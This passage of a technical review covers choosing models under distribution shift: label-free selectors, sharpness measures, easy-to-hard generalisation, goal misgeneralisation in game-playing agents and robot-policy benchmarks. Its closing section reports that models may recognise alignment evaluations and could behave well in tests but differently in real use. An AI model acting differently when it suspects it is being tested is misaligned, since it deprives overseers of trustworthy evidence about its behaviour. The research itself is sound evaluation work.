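| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 |

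Both methods ranked models well on corrupted pictures, which earlier studies had mostly used, but poorly on the last three datasets, where a spurious feature misleads the models. Most blond people in the celebrity training photos are women, so the models confidently label blond men as not blond.

The main comparison doesn't include ordinary validation accuracy, so the high correlations don't show that unlabelled images are a better way to choose a model. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, validation accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly, so the unlabelled images can hardly improve the choice.

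A high correlation across all models can also hide errors in ranking the best ones. When the shifted data were photos of objects in water and outdoor settings, ATC's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with true accuracy across all the models, but only 0.46 among the ten models that ATC ranked highest. Eight of those ten were among the ten most accurate, so ATC was useful for making a shortlist but much less useful for choosing a model from it.

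Studies of other label-free scores found a similar pattern. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that its score correctly ranked the general-purpose model below the medical ones in all three tests, but ranked two similar medical models in the wrong order each time. *NEX* (2026) ranks variants of the Qwen3 language models by their neuron activity on unlabelled problems. Over 20 comparisons, the score's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.78 and its regret averaged 2.67 points.

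A label-free score can also depend on an assumption that happens to hold in the test. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) compared 15 pretrained networks on five types of white blood cell. All 15 scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on images from the original scanner. The network that scored highest on those images ranked tenth on one new dataset, with a score of 0.552 compared with 0.704 for the best network.

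One of Sharma and Tapadiva's label-free selectors picked the network whose predictions were spread most evenly over the five cell types. On test sets with equal numbers of each type, its choices looked almost as good as the oracle's. But neutrophils usually dominate real blood samples, so a good network should predict them more often than the other types. With such unequal mixes, the selector's regret was 0.25 to 0.37 on the same scale. They found no label-free selector they considered reliable.

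If the developer can label even a few inputs, the unlabelled data can help them choose which ones. Only the inputs on which two models disagree help show which model is better. If the models disagree on 600 of 10,000 scans, labelling a random 100 of those 600 gives more information about which is better than labelling 100 scans chosen from the whole set.

### Sharpness

When the developer has no shifted inputs at all, the remaining option is to look for a property of the trained network that predicts how well it will generalise. The best-known candidate is sharpness, which measures how fast the training loss L rises when the weights θ change slightly:

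sharpness = the largest value of L(θ + ε) − L(θ) for any change ε of length at most r

Near a minimum of the loss, this is approximately λr²/2, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. λ measures how sharply the loss curves upward in the direction where it curves most.

The argument for flat minima assumes that new data change the loss function slightly. Suppose the function keeps its shape but its minimum moves by 0.1 in the direction of greatest curvature, where the curvature is λ. The loss at the trained weights then rises by λ × 0.1²/2, which is 0.5 if λ is 100 but 0.02 if λ is 4.

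A large shift may change the shape of the loss as well as move it, and then the argument no longer holds. Sharpness can also differ between networks that make identical predictions. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Doubling all the weights and biases going into a layer of these units and halving the weights going out changes the sharpness but not the predictions.

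### Choosing by network measures on corrupted pictures

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested sharpness and many other measures on three types of network trained on CIFAR-10. They varied settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), then tested the networks on corrupted and perturbed pictures. They used each measure to try to pick the network with the smallest gap between its training accuracy and its accuracy on those pictures.

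Each pick was scored by normalised regret, which is 0 for the smallest gap in the pool and 1 for the largest. Over 26 pools, mean regret was 0.144 for sharpness, 0.178 for ordinary validation accuracy and 0.394 for random choice. It was slightly lower for a version of sharpness adjusted for the size of the weights (0.132) and for a measure of how strongly small changes in the input affect the loss (0.135). The 95% intervals for sharpness (0.097 to 0.196) and validation accuracy (0.111 to 0.255) overlap widely, so the study doesn't show that sharpness is the better selector.

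The measures' reliability also depended on which training setting varied. For one type of network tested on corrupted images, many measures did about as well as chance or worse at comparing networks that differed only in learning rate, but did better when the networks differed only in weight decay.

Nakai and colleagues warn that the network with the smallest gap between training and shifted accuracy isn't always the most accurate on shifted data. A network with 80% training accuracy and 65% shifted accuracy has a gap of 15 points. Another with 100% and 75% has a gap of 25 points, but it is the better choice.

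This matters less in their main results, because they kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. A wrong prediction adds at least 0.69 to the summed loss, so no more than about 1.4% of these networks' training predictions can be wrong. If training accuracy is measured in the same way, it varies little between the networks, so a small gap means nearly the same thing as high shifted accuracy. But the researchers didn't set this limit in advance, and some comparisons between groups of measures changed without it. A developer's pool may also include networks that fit the training data much less closely.

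### A measure that predicts the gap but doesn't pick the best model

Nagarsekar and colleagues tested whether such measures can replace validation when validation no longer ranks networks reliably. They trained pools of 48 networks with different learning rates, weight decay, dropout, widths and depths, and drew 20 or 30 new pools for each task. The networks predicted properties of molecules, the fitness of protein variants, or the response of cancer cells to drugs.

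Rank transfer was 0.44 to 0.77 on the molecular tasks, even when the test molecules had unfamiliar core structures. It was only 0.19 for unseen drugs, 0.01 for the protein amylase and −0.10 for Hydrophobic Core, the protein task described earlier.

Their main measure, the proxy, is based on activations, the outputs of the network's hidden units. For each batch of training examples, they average the squared activations within each layer and then across layers. The proxy is the highest of these batch averages. The idea comes from a bound on the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. This curvature tends to be greater when activations are large. But the bound's upper limit is at least m times its lower limit, where m is the number of training examples, so two networks can both satisfy the bound even if the one with larger activations has lower curvature. The bound also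 doesn't cover dividing by layer width or averaging over layers.

The table compares the proxy with λ, the sharpness measure defined above. "Gap correlation" is the correlation between the proxy and the generalisation gap, after allowing for learning rate, width and depth. The last five columns give the median squared error on the shifted data. These errors can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Rank transfer | Gap correlation | Validation's pick | Proxy's pick | Lowest λ | Random pick | Best in pool |
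|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility of molecules in fat | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
| Unseen drugs | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Amylase | 0.01 | 0.56 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core | −0.10 | −0.30 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 20.6 |

These figures leave out networks in which most hidden units had stopped responding. The proxy was positively correlated with the gap on all the molecular tasks and on amylase, but it was not significantly better than validation on any of the four tasks chosen in advance for the main comparison. On Hydrophobic Core, the correlation was negative, so choosing the lowest proxy favoured networks with larger gaps. Adding each network's validation rank to its proxy rank made the choice significantly worse on this task, even though it was the one where validation left the most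 room for improvement.

Even a perfect prediction of the gap would not be enough, because

shifted loss = training loss + generalisation gap

Choosing the network with the smaller gap between training and shifted loss can give the worse network. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.50 has a shifted loss of 0.60, while one with a training loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.30 has a shifted loss of 0.70. Combining the proxy with training loss may help. In a further experiment without validation data, the combination gave a lower median shifted loss than training loss alone on all four tasks, though Nagarsekar and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were significant.

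Flatness didn't reliably help either. Among Hydrophobic Core networks with the same width and depth, those at sharper minima had lower shifted error (correlation −0.76). On the fat-solubility task, the correlation was near zero (−0.05).

### Collapsed predictors

The proxy's most impressive result came from networks that had learned almost nothing. Before the researchers removed any networks, choosing by the proxy beat choosing by validation on amylase in all 20 pools and lowered the squared error by a median of 1.39. But in the typical network chosen this way, 99.8% of the hidden units output zero for every training example tested, so the network predicts nearly the same value for every protein variant.

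Dead units have zero activation, so a network full of them has a proxy close to zero and looks ideal. Its λ is also close to the lowest possible value. On amylase, such networks had low error because the shift was so severe that always predicting the training average was hard to beat. After the networks with mostly dead units were removed, 18 of the 20 pools had no candidate that did better than that average. A constant prediction can't help a researcher decide which protein variants to make, even if its squared error is low.

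Removing only the networks with exactly constant predictions didn't solve the problem, because the proxy then selected nearly constant ones. Its advantage shrank and lost statistical significance only after the researchers removed networks with more than half their units dead. They chose this rule after seeing the result, so it explains the proxy's success but hasn't been tested as a selection method. Before trusting a measure that favors low activity or flatness, a developer can still check whether the chosen network's predictions vary and compare its error with that of a constant prediction.

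These networks were small and had no normalisation layers, which made dead units more common. Larger pretrained networks may behave differently.

Nagarsekar and colleagues also checked whether making the test set harder is enough to change the models' ranking. In the drug data, they moved the examples that all the models did poorly on into the test set and easier ones into the validation set. Rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one run and 0.71 in another. The models mostly did poorly on the same examples, so moving these lowered all their scores by similar amounts. The experiment is somewhat circular because the models' own errors defined which examples were difficult, but it shows that a harder test set can leave the ranking unchanged.

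## Do models trained and chosen on easy problems solve harder ones?

Developers often have many easy problems with reliable answers but few hard ones, because experts take longer over hard problems and make more mistakes. It would therefore be convenient to use the easy problems both to train models and to choose among them. Easy-to-hard generalisation is a model's performance on harder problems after training on easier ones of the same kind. Most studies of it measure how much performance a model loses by training on easy data, and fewer test whether the model that does best on easy problems also does best on hard ones.

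### What makes a problem hard?

The sum 4,000,000 + 2,000,000 is harder than 999 + 1 if we count digits, but easier if we count carries. Similarly, *DART* (2026) notes that a puzzle designer can make a problem harder by making it larger or by giving less information.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) measured the difficulty of exam and quiz questions in seven ways. Six reflect difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the number of words in the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly smaller language models predict the answer after training on similar questions. Llama-2-70b, a language model with 70 billion weights, did worse on harder questions by every measure. But the measures correlated only weakly with each other,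 so a question that is hard by one may be easy by another.

Another approach is to estimate difficulty from the successes and failures of many models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

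probability that model j answers question i correctly = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i)))

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Kordi and colleagues fitted this formula to the recorded answers of more than 4,300 language models on each of six benchmarks. Newer models that had played no part in the estimates also did worse on the questions rated as harder.

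These ratings mostly correlated weakly with human measures of difficulty. On MATH, a set of competition problems, difficulty for models had a correlation of 0.56 with the length of the answer but −0.08 with the number of reasoning steps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the correlation with the number of steps was 0.49. Sorting MATH by steps will therefore rank different problems as hard than sorting it by answer length, and only answer length is much of a guide to difficulty for models.

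A problem's difficulty also depends on the model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not solve on every attempt. Changing the model moved 32.3% of the problems to a different group (never solved, sometimes solved or always solved). The limit on response length also affects measured difficulty, because a model may run out of room on a problem it could have solved. For a fair comparison, the difficulty ratings should come from models outside the candidate pool.

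### Longer sums and new combinations

In a length test, we train a network on short problems and test it on longer ones. Suppose we train a network to add numbers of up to three digits. To add 274 and 158 the way schools teach it, we start on the right with 4 + 8 = 12, write 2 and carry 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1, and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 gives 432. A network that learned to repeat this step could add numbers of any length. But a network could instead learn separate rules for the units, tens and hundreds, which would get every three-digit sum right but include no rule for the fourth digit. Both networks would score the same in validation on three-digit sums, so this is a case of underspecification.

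Hase and colleagues describe several earlier findings on such tests. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, extrapolate better when they can carry out the whole procedure in a single pass. Letting a network repeat its computation more times on longer problems also helps. Even when it reasoned step by step, GPT-3.5 could struggle with simple maths problems that needed more steps than those in its fine-tuning data.

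More recent work shows that problems of intermediate length help a model learn long ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train models to multiply numbers of various lengths. When the training data covered a smooth range of lengths, the models learned the short problems first and then longer ones. When there were large gaps between the lengths, progress on the long problems stalled for long periods, and sometimes permanently. Because the models trained on the long problems too, the study doesn't test whether they can solve problems of lengths they had never seen.

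A composition test uses new combinations of familiar parts. In Lake and Baroni's SCAN, from 2018, a network translates commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training data includes "jump" only on its own, along with commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", and the network is then tested on "jump twice". Another version trains on commands with short action sequences and tests on longer ones. The recurrent networks Lake and Baroni tested did poorly on such tests.

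Later language models did much better when prompted to break each command into simpler parts and solve those first. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that this method reached perfect accuracy on SCAN. The comparison with the older networks isn't quite fair, because those were trained only on SCAN, while the language models were trained on text with many sentences containing words like "twice".

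Puzzles with adjustable size now serve a similar purpose, and the results depend on the training examples as well as the size:

- In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), models trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled by up to three rotations solved some cubes scrambled by four or five.
- *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tested models on block-stacking puzzles with 6–10 blocks, more than in training. Models trained on uniformly random moves reached none of the goals. On these larger puzzles, the probabilities they gave to moves no longer separated valid from invalid ones. Models trained on a variant of the random-move data showed no such decline.
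- *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that models struggled with mazes whose shortest route had many turns or directions. Further training on complex mazes restored their performance.

### Evidence for training on easy data

Hase and colleagues compared three versions of a model on the same hard questions: one trained on easy examples, one trained on hard examples and one with no examples at all. They summarise the result as

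supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. If a model scores 50% without examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, easy data recovers 80% of the gap.

The experiments used four question-answering datasets and mostly base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They either put eight to ten examples in the prompt or trained the model on 160. With examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b recovered 70–100% of the gap for all six human measures of difficulty. On college science questions, the figure fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones, so the easier examples helped less.

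Easy data can even be the better choice, because its labels are more reliable. When Hase and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the easy data and 20% of the hard data, models trained on the easy data did better on hard questions than models trained on the hard data. The researchers think a few examples draw out knowledge the model already has rather than teaching it something new. They couldn't check whether the test questions had appeared in the models' original training data.

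Sun and colleagues instead used easy data to train an evaluator, a model that scores proposed solutions. They trained it on MATH problems of levels 1–3 and used it on problems up to level 5, reasoning that checking a solution may be easier than finding one. A second model wrote many solutions to each problem, and they chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. This weighted voting beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones.

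The same approach worked on programming problems. Using an evaluator trained on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 programs, instead of taking a single program, raised a 34-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 14.5% to 25.8% on interview problems and from 4.4% to 10.0% on competition problems.

Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models with 7 billion weights.

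| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–5 | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–3, then reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The final model beat the one fine-tuned on all levels, but reinforcement learning helped mostly with easy problems. Judging by the percentages, 262 of the 500 test problems are hard, and the final model solved 23 more easy problems but only 3 more hard ones than the model fine-tuned on levels 1–3. The voting results are much stronger evidence of easy-to-hard generalisation.

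### Evidence against

Kordi and colleagues split each of their six benchmarks into ten equal bins by estimated difficulty. They fine-tuned seven instruction-following models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, until some models did worse than before fine-tuning. Training on hard questions also had limited benefits for easy ones. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest bins became less accurate on easy questions.

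Individual results are uncertain because Kordi and colleagues used a single seed and some bins are small. ARC, a set of school science questions, has only 117 questions per bin, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The overall pattern is more reliable because it recurs across models and datasets.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels. They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning on one level at a time. The table gives accuracy on held-out level 5 problems.

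| Model | Before training | Trained on level 1 | Trained on level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 22.5% | 32.5% | 47.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 50.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |

By Hase and colleagues' formula, easy data recovered 40% of the gap for the smaller model and none for the larger one. But the scores differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that each level has 40 problems and that the larger model's whole gap is a single problem. Only the smaller model's results are real evidence that hard training data was better.

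### Why do the studies disagree?

Kordi and colleagues suspect that the human measures of difficulty explain the different results, because questions that people find hard may include many that models find easy. This can't be the full explanation, since Hase and colleagues got similar results with their model-based measure. The size of the difficulty gap may matter more, because both studies found that transfer weakens as the gap grows. With the model-based measure, Hase and colleagues compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, while Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest tenth with the hardest tenth.

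The two studies also used different baselines. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy data with training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compared it with no further training. On ARC, Hase and colleagues found no difference between easy and hard examples, and Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from any difficulty bin. These results can both be right, because easy data is as good as hard data if neither helps.

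An instruction-following model can already answer questions, so fine-tuning may bring out less additional ability than it does in a base model. This may explain some of the conflicting results, though Hase and colleagues reported similar results for a chat-trained version of Llama-2. Model size seems to matter less. Recovery was similar in models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and Kordi and colleagues saw limited transfer at every size they tried.

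The training method makes a difference. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on planning tasks. In one task, fetching the mower takes 5 minutes, checking the fuel 5, checking the parts 15, starting the engine 5 and mowing 60. The two checks can happen at the same time, so the shortest total is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes. A task's complexity is the number of nodes and edges in its graph, which is roughly the number of steps plus the number of rules about their order.

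Lin and colleagues trained Qwen models on 802 tasks of complexity 14 or lower and tested them on simple and complex tasks. Reinforcement learning helped most on the complex tasks. Training on a stronger model's reasoning or on the model's own successful reasoning also helped, but training on final answers alone did not. With all four methods, accuracy still fell as complexity rose. The methods used the same tasks, so the differences between them must come from the training. No study has varied the method, the starting model and the measure of difficulty together, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the wider disagreement.

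### Training on extremely easy or hard problems

The training method also determines whether a model can learn from problems that are far too hard for it. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model try each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The model learns to favour attempts with a positive advantage. If all attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, the model has no difference to learn from. The useful problems are therefore those with some successes and some failures, although *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that problems with similar success rates can affect training very differently.

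*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved models on easy problems but had little effect on hard ones, even when the models trained only on hard problems. With longer training on hard problems, the models gradually got worse at easy ones. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that such hard problems are unlearnable. Across 156 problems labelled unlearnable, the average reward rose in all five training runs, by about 0.03 per 100 steps, compared with 0.11 for problems labelled learnable and 0.37 for easy ones.

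A flat average can also hide progress. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), the trained model could solve some previously unsolved problems within 256 attempts, but could no longer solve others that it used to solve.

The difficulty of the training problems matters much less if a teacher model gives feedback on every token (a word or part of one). In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) had a student model write solutions and trained it to match the probabilities that a teacher gave to each token. The student's accuracy was nearly the same whether it trained on 25,000 maths problems that the teacher solved on all four attempts, 25,000 that the teacher never solved or 25,000 chosen at random. Training on grade-school problems or on extremely hard ones still gave over 80% of the gain from the usual mixture.

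The skills also carried over to long problems made by joining several short ones, but mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. With a teacher from a different base model, one student barely improved on long problems, even though that teacher was more accurate. So easy problems can be enough when the feedback is rich, but these results don't apply directly to methods that learn only from final answers.

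### Choosing on easy data

Training models on easy problems and choosing them on easy problems are separate decisions, and evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained their evaluators on levels 1–3 but chose reinforcement-learning checkpoints using 500 validation problems from all five levels. Their results therefore don't show what happens when developers have no labelled hard problems to choose checkpoints with.

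In the Rasch model, a network with higher ability is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so choosing on easy problems would always work in principle. In practice, the easy questions may be too easy to show which network is better.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (difficulty −2) | 98.2% | 99.3% | About 760 |
| Hard questions (difficulty 2.5) | 37.8% | 62.2% | About 30 |

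The last column gives the number of questions at which the expected lead equals two standard errors. Both models score close to 100% on the easy questions, so a difference that is obvious on hard questions almost disappears. Hard questions can be better for choosing between the models even when their labels are unreliable. On a two-class task with a quarter of the labels wrong at random, the 24-point lead would shrink to about 12 points, still ten times the lead on the easy questions.

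Chen and colleagues' scores show the ceiling in real models. Each model size has six candidates: the original model and five versions trained on different levels. Five of the six larger models tie at 97.5% on level 1. The next table shows the regret, in percentage points, when we choose the candidate with the highest accuracy on one level and then use it on level 5. When candidates tie, more than one regret is possible.

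| Level used to choose | Rank transfer to level 5 (3 billion) | Regret (3 billion) | Rank transfer to level 5 (7 billion) | Regret (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 2.5 or 15 | 0.70 | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 0.00 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 or 5 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.68 | 2.5 |

For the smaller models, choosing on level 1 was hardly better than choosing at random, which has an average regret of 9.2 points, while levels 3 and 4 led to the best choice. The larger models performed so similarly on level 5 that any choice among them would have had low regret. These figures are only illustrative, because a regret of 15 points is six problems and Chen and colleagues had already used the same test problems to pick each model's checkpoint.

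In other studies, the method that did best on easier problems also did best on harder ones. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compared two ways of training game-playing models, and made the games harder by adding boxes to Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and mines to Minesweeper. Both models did worse as difficulty rose, but the same one led at every level, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 on the hardest Minesweeper boards. In Lin and colleagues' study of planning, reinforcement learning was the best method on both simple and complex tasks.

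A small lead on easy tasks can also understate the lead on harder ones. *RynnBrain* (2026) compared its own robot-planning model with Gemini 3 Pro, which was competitive on some simpler tasks but fell far behind as the tasks became more complex. The comparison favoured the RynnBrain model, which had been fine-tuned on demonstrations of those tasks.

Candidates are most likely to rank differently on easy and hard questions when some have trained on harder problems than others. Kordi and colleagues often found that training on hard questions improved accuracy on hard questions but not on easy ones, and sometimes made accuracy on easy ones worse. Choosing models by their accuracy on easy questions would then reject those that had improved most on hard ones. The Rasch model can't represent this, because it gives each model a single ability for all questions.

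A developer without labels for the hardest problems can still choose between models using the hardest problems that experts can label reliably, ideally ones the models get right about half the time. If the models rank differently on easy and medium problems, their ranking may well change again on hard ones. In that case, even a few dozen labelled hard problems could help more than hundreds of extra easy ones.

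## Does an agent that succeeds in its training setting pursue the same goal elsewhere?

Most models in the last section failed on hard problems because they lacked some ability. An agent, which is a model that takes a series of actions in an environment, can also fail by using its abilities to pursue the wrong goal. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which uses a reward function R to score their behaviour. Suppose another function, R′, gives the same score as R in every training situation. An agent that pursues R′ then earns as much reward in training as one that pursues R, so the rewards can't favour either. This is another case of underspecification, but here the agents differ in their goals.

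### A coin that always lay in the same place

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. A program generates each level from a seed, so the supply is practically unlimited. With enough training levels and time, agents learned to play all of those levels nearly perfectly. CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, in which an agent can't do well by memorising a few levels.

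In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels that varied a lot but always had a coin at the end. The agents got a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

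An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so its success rate can be misleading. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran right past the coin, so it may have gained those 3.63 points just by being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Even 100,000 levels hadn't taught it to go for the coin, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also replicated the original result.

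A little variety in the coin's position during training helped much more. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the test.

The amount needed depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then let its position vary within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer told them exactly where the cheese was. Other games produced different wrong goals:

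| Game | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Often collected every key before opening the remaining chests |

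In the example with the line and the gem, the training rewards fit both "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing", so training may not even determine which behaviour counts as a mistake. The agent failed if the developer meant the first goal but succeeded if the developer meant the second.

### A lost skill or a different goal?

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and reaching the end without the coin as a failure of goal. In the second case, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than getting the coin. The researchers consider goal failures potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

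Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One says that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the other that it was following some fixed rule with no goal behind it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over goals R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over rules d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent earns low reward in the new setting, but on average its behaviour fits a model of a goal-directed agent (p_agent) better than a model of a device without goals (p_device). In a small grid world, this method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path that led reliably to the goal's old location. It assigned only 0.07 to a path from an agent that had memorised its moves and got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so in practice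 testers have to change the environment and watch what the agent does.

The coin had always been next to a wall in training, so the CoinRun agents might have learned to head for the wall or simply to run right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which showed that it had learned to run right. But the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin hardly affected its estimates. One training run had therefore produced two different wrong goals, both compatible with high scores in training.

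### Robot arms on changed tasks

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many policies now score close to 100% on LIBERO, but its test conditions closely resemble its training conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes policies that made the same grasping movement when the target object was gone, and reached for an object's usual place when the object was somewhere else. They also moved in nearly the same way when the instruction was a string of meaningless tokens.

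The benchmark adds 42 kinds of change without altering the task's goal or the test for success. Static shifts (22 kinds), such as a moved object or a different camera position, are in place before the robot starts. Runtime shifts (20 kinds), such as a new obstacle in its path or a delay in its camera images, occur while it is working. The table shows success rates (%) on eight tasks for some of the 17 policies.

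| Policy | Normal conditions | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π₀.₅ | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| Mean of all 17 | 89.5 | 57.4 | 62.9 |

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, static shifts lower the policies' scores by 32.1 points on average, and runtime shifts lower them by 26.5. The order of the 17 policies holds up fairly well, with rank transfer of about 0.77 for static shifts and 0.93 for runtime shifts. LingBot-VA, which has the best normal score, is also the best under runtime shifts and is 2.5 points behind the best policy under static shifts. The paper emphasises that rankings can reverse: FastWAM leads π₀.₅ by 4.5 points under normal conditions but trails it by 3.7 under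 runtime shifts.

That good choice depended on a 0.7-point lead over FastWAM. Choosing FastWAM instead would have led to a regret of 15.3 under static shifts. The top five policies differ by at most 1.4 points in normal conditions but by up to 15.3 under static shifts, so normal scores hardly help to choose among them.

Success rates alone don't show whether a robot has lost a skill or kept the skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, a robot arm that replays a memorised movement has lost a skill, while one that steers to the soup's usual place from any starting position has the wrong goal. A tester could distinguish the two by changing the robot's starting position, moving the soup and seeing where the hand goes.

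Combined shifts can lower success rates far more than single ones. π₀.₅ succeeded 70.0% of the time under one static shift and 92.5% under another. If the failures were independent, it would succeed about 65% of the time under both together, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other policies also fell to between 9% and 13% under the combination. Such similar scores could mean that the combination makes most of the tasks impossible, and human demonstrations would show whether it does.

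Training on changed tasks helped with some types of change much more than others. After π₀.₅ trained on ten recordings for each of eight other tasks, its average success rate over five types of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With altered cameras, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

### Safety tests and real use

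Developers test language models for dishonesty and rule-breaking in invented scenarios, and use the results to predict what the models will do in real use. But the scenarios and real use are different distributions, and if a model can tell them apart, it can behave well in the tests and differently in real use. Similarly, the agent's goal became clear only when the coin was somewhere other than its training position.

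The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good test results less informative about how the model would behave in use. It isn't evidence that the model would misbehave, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise.

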